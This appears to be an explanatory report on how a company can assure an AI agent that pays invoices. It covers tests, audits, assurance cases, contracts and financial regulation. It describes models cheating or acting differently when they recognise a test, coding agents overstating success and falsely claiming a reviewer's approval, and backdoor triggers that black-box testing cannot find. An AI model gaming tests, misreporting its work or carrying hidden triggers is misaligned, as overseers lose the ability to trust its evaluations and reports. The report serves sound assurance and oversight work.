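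It is less clear whether recognition changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, findings about one model may not apply to its immediate successor.

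*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to review transcripts of automated behavioral audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

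A model can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, though people usually worry that it will behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behavior more common, and adding awareness made it rarer. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found at OpenAI that all six models studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles on long tasks in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and a false description shifted its performance in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.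 An invoice agent that mistook a test of caution for a test of speed might pay an invoice it would have held in real use.

Other studies found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of models with public weights. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 25 models, only five of which had a compliance gap above 1%. There is strong evidence that leading models can recognize many tests, but the evidence on how this affects their behavior is mixed, so testers can't tell which way a result is wrong and can't correct it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model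 seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Testing still has some value if the model fails to recognize some of the tests. Suppose a model mistakes 10% of the company's test invoices for real ones, and misbehaves only on invoices it classifies as real. If it misbehaves on all of those, 30 tests give a 95% chance of catching it. If it misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 of them, the company needs about 30,000 tests for the same chance, instead of the 3,000 it would need if the model took every test invoice for a real one. If the model recognized every test, testing could not catch this misbehavior.

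The company can make its tests harder to recognize by using real invoices and the same route as the live agent. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations partly for this reason. But replays can retain traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of old conversations, the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

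### The debate over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues write about auditors, who examine AI systems on behalf of regulators or the public, but most of their criticisms also apply to integrators. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If the invoice agent refuses to pay a disguised fraud, the company can't tell whether the model spotted it or a filter caught it, and the provider may change the filter next week. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. And when auditors ask a language model to explain its decision, the explanation often doesn't match the reasoning that produced the decision.

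Attackers with access to a model's weights can mount stronger attacks because they can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, and so search for failures directly instead of by trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An integrator can reuse these attacks, but if one fails on a closed model, that doesn't show the model lacks the weakness.

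Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Tlaie and Farrell also argue for deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), and compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Tests show what the model did, which a training document that describes good intentions may not. Black-box testing also works whatever is inside the system, and carries less risk of leaking the provider's secrets. Casper and colleagues don't deny that such tests are useful. The two sides disagree mainly about which claims require more than black-box testing.

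Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, try to draw that line. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavior sufficient evidence that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within a stated bound, but insufficient evidence that it has no hidden objective and doesn't deceive. For the invoice company, the division might look like this:

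| Claim | Can outside tests support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can process a credit note | Yes, a few successes are enough |
| It mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices like last month's | Yes, with about 3,000 clean, representative tests |
| It has no hidden trigger | No |
| It would act the same way if it were certain nobody was testing it | No |

Seth and Sankarapu also say that behavior can support claims about bounds on robustness. This is right for a specified list of disturbances, such as changes of date format, but not for claims that cover an intelligent attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored model can look exactly like a robust one even though a small change to any input would flip its answer.

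Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and examined seven closely. All seven include claims that independent evaluators cannot check with the access they have now. They judge that California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, presumes a kind of access that no independent evaluator routinely gets. A provider's compliance with such a law is therefore weak evidence that its model has no hidden objective.

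### How much the worst case should worry a customer

Srivastava built these models as worst cases to defeat testers, and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models hide anything. A provider also has a lot to lose from planting a backdoor. The invoice company may reasonably believe that its model has none, but that belief would rest on what it knows about the provider, and its 10,000 clean tests would have added almost nothing.

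Such background knowledge is still evidence, and the company can use it to estimate the expected loss from the remaining risk. Suppose it judges that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has planted a backdoor and will use it. If the fraudster could take $10 million before anyone noticed, the expected loss is $10,000. Payment limits that cap the loss at $100,000 reduce the expected loss to $100. The company can also draw on other organizations' experience. If thousands of them have used the model for months, someone would probably have noticed an accidental fault in reading common invoices, but not a planted trigger that its owner is saving for one victim.

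The company can also keep many triggers from reaching the model by limiting the model's input. If its software extracts only the supplier, amount, date and order number from each invoice, a string in the reference line never reaches the model. The remaining fields can still contain a trigger. The amount alone can take 500,000 values below $5,000, counting cents, and the trigger in Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example was in the last digits of an amount. If the input were only four yes-or-no fields, the company could test all 16 possible inputs, but it could then replace the model with a table of the 16 answers. An agent is useful because it can handle inputs that nobody listed in advance, and those inputs leave room for a trigger.

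Another defense disrupts triggers without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe adding different random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, it hardly changes the average. An attacker who expects this can design a trigger that survives the noise, and too much noise spoils the answers to honest inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some cases a defender with only black-box access can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The guarantee requires the task to have suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that deciding whether to pay an invoice has it.

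Monitoring records real use, so no one has to guess what that use will look like. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own use. About 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading oversight, such as falsely claiming a review agent's approval. Few of those agents had any reason to think they were being tested. But monitoring can detect a trigger only after it has fired, and only if the result looks wrong. If a backdoor caused an agent to approve a plausible invoice from a listed supplier, the payment might look like any other. The first sign of a date trigger would be the first bad payment of 2027, so the cap on losses matters more here than the monitor's accuracy.

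Access to the model's weights would help a great deal, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But most alarms would be false if deception were rare. Training the probes also requires known examples of deception, and there are none for a trigger that nobody has seen. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

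Srivastava offers a guarantee for testers who can look inside the model, but it assumes that they already have a probe for the hidden state, know the probe's error rates, and have samples from real use. One of its formulas is also wrong. If a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half of the triggers, the "corrected" estimate of the loss on triggered inputs is twice the true value. The number of samples that Srivastava derives is therefore unreliable, though the bounds for black-box testing don't depend on it.

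Some backdoors can't be detected even with full access to the weights. In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, an attacker runs an honest training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can tell the resulting weights from clean ones. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed after they are drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that ordinary networks go through, so nobody has shown that a modern language model could contain one.

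Developers have the weights, the training data and far more test results than any customer, yet they still revise their judgments when they see how their models behave. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low", but raised it to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

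## Combining tests, provider evidence and rules into a case for deployment

Someone at the invoice company must use test results, payment rules and promises from the provider to decide whether the agent may pay invoices without approval. An assurance case organizes this material into an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example, and engineers have long written similar documents for railways and nuclear plants.

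The argument starts with a top claim and divides it into subclaims that would together make it true. The writers give the evidence for each subclaim and list the doubts that could defeat it. The invoice company's top claim might read:

> Until June 30, 2027, version 12 of the agent, running on one pinned model through the provider's own API, may pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval. It will mishandle fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000, and fraud through newly changed bank accounts will cost at most $100,000.

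The claim names a version, a route and an end date because the evidence may not hold for any others. A short case for it could have five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Basis | Known doubt | Suspend approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mishandles fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000 | 3,000 clean runs on randomly chosen past invoices | Tested | Next year's invoices may differ | Clerks find five errors in a month's sample |
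| Every payment matches an open order and goes to a listed account | Rules in the payment service | Enforced | Someone may corrupt the supplier database | One payment breaks a rule |
| Fraud through newly changed accounts costs at most $100,000 | Daily limit; a call to each supplier within two days | Enforced, if clerks make the calls | A clerk may skip a call | A changed account is still unconfirmed after two days |
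| The model in use is the one the company tested | Provider's promise about the pinned name; daily change tests | Trusted, partly tested | Small or partial changes can escape the tests | A change alarm persists when repeated |
| Nobody has planted a trigger in the model | Provider's documents; outside audits, if any | Trusted | Tests from outside can't settle it | A credible report of tampering appears |

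"Tested" means the company itself measured the behavior. "Enforced" means its own software or staff make the subclaim true whatever the model does, and "trusted" means it relies mainly on what someone else says. The label for the $100,000 limit is qualified because software enforces the daily limit but only people can make the phone calls.

### How much rests on trust

The company can test how much a subclaim matters by removing it and checking which parts of the top claim still hold. For example, without the subclaim that nobody has planted a trigger in the model, the limit on fraud still holds because the payment service applies it regardless of which model wrote the request. But the failure rate could rise above 1 in 1,000 if the trigger is common enough.

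Deleting the subclaim that the model is unchanged weakens the case more. The 3,000 clean runs would then describe a model the company no longer uses, and nothing else in the table supports the failure rate. The company can't prevent model changes, so it should spend money on detecting them quickly. If a new model mishandled 1% of invoices, checking 40 random decisions a day would probably reveal the problem within a week, but by then the agent would have mishandled about 140 invoices.

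The doubts also add up. If the company thinks the five subclaims have a 5%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 15%:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one is false}) \le \sum_i \Pr(\text{subclaim } i \text{ is false})$$

The bound holds even if the subclaims tend to fail together. But the percentages are judgments, which the company can't take directly from its test results.

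A case with 20 subclaims, each with a 2% chance of being false, could leave as much as 40% doubt about its top claim, which is one reason to prefer a short case.

### When approval ends

Evidence from outside audits of AI companies also goes out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically if an important assumption fails. They also want faster-changing things to be checked more often, with automated monitoring of API behavior, a review after each major release or incident, and occasional deep assessments of slower-changing matters such as governance.

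The invoice company can maintain its own case this way. It tests for provider changes every day, reruns the regression suite after an alarm or a new system prompt, and reconsiders the whole argument every six months. If a developer rewrites the prompt, version 12 becomes version 13, and version 12's approval doesn't carry over.

The organization should choose the thresholds before it needs them. In 30 days, the clerks check 1,200 random decisions. If the agent mishandles 1 invoice in 1,000, they will find five or more errors in less than 1% of months, so a satisfactory agent will rarely be suspended under the table's threshold of five. If it mishandles 1 in 100, they will almost certainly find at least five. But if it mishandles 3 in 1,000, three times the rate the top claim allows, they will find at least five in only about 29% of months.

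Suspending the agent also requires a fallback. At two minutes per invoice, processing a day's invoices by hand takes nine people. A company with three clerks can't really suspend its agent, and whoever is in charge will be tempted to explain the alarm away. The company can instead lower the payment limit so that more invoices go to the clerks. Three clerks can handle about 720 invoices a day, so the company can work out in advance which limit would send them that many.

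### System cards and outside evaluations

The two trusted subclaims depend on evidence from other people. The most accessible source is usually the system card, the developer's published description of a model's tests and safeguards. It can include information that no customer could discover alone, such as Claude Mythos 5 recognizing tests without saying so.

But the developer writes one card for all its customers. Before the invoice company uses a result from it, someone should check that the result is for the exact model the agent calls, and find out which reasoning setting, tools, system prompt and filters the developer used. The filters alone may make a large difference, and may partly explain why one Gemini model gave far more harmful answers by one route than by another. If the card describes different settings from the agent's, the company can use it to choose which tests to run, but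 shouldn't count its figures as evidence of the agent's failure rate.

Some cards include results from outside evaluators, who are more independent. But according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), these evaluators usually have limited access to the model, limited and often unverifiable information about it, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

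These evaluators mostly test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. To find the upper limit of its abilities, they may use a version that doesn't refuse requests, with the safety classifiers switched off. That method is sensible for their purpose, but ordinary customers never use that configuration, and the results have little bearing on whether an agent will pay duplicate invoices.

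The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which it allows to mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Since the Code doesn't explain what these mean in practice, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
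| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

Matching the levels to the Code's terms is the researchers' own interpretation. On that reading, evaluators with "best practice" access may have seen little more than a customer does, although they may have seen it before release. The names for types of access also vary. Hurel and colleagues, whose scheme appeared at the start, count the ability to fine-tune a model as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box. An integrator should therefore look for a description of what the evaluators could do and ignore the label.

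More access makes a clean result more convincing, because evaluators who can see inside a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. With more time, evaluators can also rerun tests and correct false alarms. But a clean AL1 result has the same weakness as the company's own clean tests, since neither would reveal a rare trigger.

Providers have reasons to be careful about access. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that log probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, which may help explain why few closed models return them to customers. Charnock and colleagues think legal and technical safeguards can manage most of this risk when evaluators are given access. Other industries use nondisclosure agreements, document rooms on the company's premises, and temporary accounts.

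Even an AL3 evaluation covers only the model that the evaluators received. It doesn't show whether the provider later changed the weights, or whether the model behaves the same way with the invoice agent's tools.

### Audits of the provider

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine a developer's whole company as well as its models. Auditors with access to confidential information would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For the invoice company, unintended behavior and tampering matter most.

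The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the developer's statements, and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues make this the near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the audited company.

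AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits would support different parts of the invoice company's case, though neither would show whether the agent can read a credit note. An AAL-1 audit might help with claims about a particular model, but only if the auditors examined the version and settings that the agent uses. If they examined its predecessor, the company would have to argue that the two are similar, and comparisons of successive models give little reason to assume so. An AAL-2 audit could examine who can alter the weights and how the developer would notice a change. The subclaim about planted triggers needs this evidence, which the company can't get by testing the agent on more invoices. The findings might also stay valid through several model releases.

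Who controls publication makes a large difference to what a clean report is worth. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Suppose a sound provider always gets a clean report, and a provider with a serious flaw gets one 20% of the time. If each provider has one audit and must publish it, a clean report divides the odds of a flaw by five. If a flawed provider can hire three auditors and publish only the best report, its chance of having a clean one to show is

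$$1-0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

The same clean report now only halves the odds. This assumes the auditors' mistakes are independent, but the company should still ask how many assessments the provider commissioned and whether the provider could have withheld any. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop this kind of shopping for auditors, along with disclosure of financial ties.

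Many of the proposal's authors work at organizations that assess AI systems and might gain business from it, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their diagnosis could still be right, and they call for an outside body to supervise auditors. Under the proposal, customers such as integrators might get only a summary or a redacted copy of an audit report, while the audited company's board and executives, and in some cases its regulators, read the full version.

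### What providers' published terms promise

The company can also ask the provider to commit to things in writing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents already contain some commitments, though with important gaps:

| Subject | Published commitment | What it leaves open | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Anthropic says the weights and configuration behind a model ID won't change | Anthropic can still change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic | Notice of changes to those parts |
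| Retirement | At least 60 days' notice from Anthropic for publicly released models; at least six months from OpenAI for generally available ones | OpenAI can move faster for safety or compliance | Enough time to test a replacement |
| Filtering and rerouting | Anthropic's API returns a special stop reason when a classifier declines a request | OpenAI may not notify organizations when it intervenes | A marker on every response that a filter or reroute affected |

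These commitments appear in documentation that the provider can rewrite, so the company's lawyers should check whether its contract incorporates those pages. If the company buys through a reseller, they should also check whether the reseller makes the same commitments, because the provider's commitments to its own customers don't automatically bind the reseller.

None of the commitments in the table gives a customer the right to inspect anything. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outside assessors access to confidential information typically do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. A company that processes 2,000 invoices a day probably can't negotiate such a contract, but it could more realistically ask for summaries of outside audits and a named contact for incidents. Governments have more bargaining power, and Brundage and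 colleagues recommend that they require audits when they buy AI systems. Smaller customers of the same provider might benefit from those audits too.

How much retirement notice the company needs depends on its target error rate. To show that a replacement mishandles fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000, clerks have to check 3,000 test runs and find no errors, which takes 100 hours. Five full-time clerks can do that in half a week, so 60 days' notice leaves time for several attempts. If the target were 1 in 14,000, the same five clerks would need seven weeks to check 42,000 runs, and one failed candidate would make the company miss the retirement date.

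Contracts also determine who pays for a failure. Software suppliers often limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. If the model costs three cents per invoice, the invoice company pays about $22,000 a year. Under such a limit, it could recover at most about $22,000 of a $100,000 loss, even if it proved that the provider was at fault. The company should also find out whether its own insurance covers mistakes by AI agents. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks, and urge governments to decide quickly.

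A clause that requires the provider to give notice of changes also lets the company measure how well its own tests detect them. If the provider announces ten changes in a year and the tests detected six, their power to detect changes of that kind is roughly 60%. If the tests signal a change that the provider didn't announce, the company can ask the provider about that specific result. Without notices, the company has few ways to learn which changes its tests miss, because it has no record of them.

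### What supervisors and the law require

A financial firm that runs a similar agent may also have to satisfy a supervisor. The United States, Singapore and the EU divide the work between the integrator and the model's maker in very different ways.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on April 17, 2026 about the mathematical models that banks use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance does cover vendor products and how to validate them. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank for not following it.

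The guidance excludes agentic AI, so it does not cover a bank's invoice agent. It also excludes deterministic software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as fixed payment rules. It would probably cover a statistical detector that flags unusual numbers of changed bank accounts. Oddly, the bank would then have federal guidance on validating the detector but none, from this document, on validating the agent being monitored. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment in the near future on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

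The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, included agents in its AI guidelines from the start. The final guidelines, issued on October 7, 2026, apply to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions will be accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. An institution therefore can't answer a complaint about a wrong payment by blaming its provider.

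MAS leaves the method largely to each institution. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's main expectations as clear accountability, managing risks throughout a system's life, managing third-party risks, and effort in proportion to the risk. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) adds that boards and senior managers should set the institution's risk appetite. For an invoice agent, this suggests that senior managers, not developers, should approve the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and the $100,000 limit.

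Institutions have until October 7, 2027 to meet the expectations about oversight and risk management systems. They have another year to meet those about controls over a system's life cycle and the staff and tools to run them. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. In the meantime, firms can get practical help from a toolkit with case studies, which MAS developed with 24 organizations, including banks and insurers, and published in March 2026.

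*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes good practices that MAS found when it reviewed selected banks. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* summarizes the review as finding that third-party AI requires compensatory testing, meaning that the bank tests more to make up for what it doesn't know. In November 2025, MAS proposed that controls on third-party AI should match the importance of the risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An institution that has to answer for a model it can't inspect has good reason to do the extra testing, however its supervisor words the expectation.

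Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to give documentation to anyone who intends to build one into their own AI system. It must be current and good enough for the integrator to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it from August 2, 2026. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

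An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, rules on acceptable use, the release date, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also commit to answering an integrator's reasonable requests for more information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Makers can still protect their trade secrets.

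The invoice company could use such documents to check that its agent is within the model's intended uses, but they would fill few of the gaps in its case. The annex doesn't require the maker to give integrators its safety test results. For models with systemic risk, the Act requires documentation of evaluation results, but the maker keeps it for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Article 53 gives the integrator no right to see those results, though the maker may publish them in a system card.
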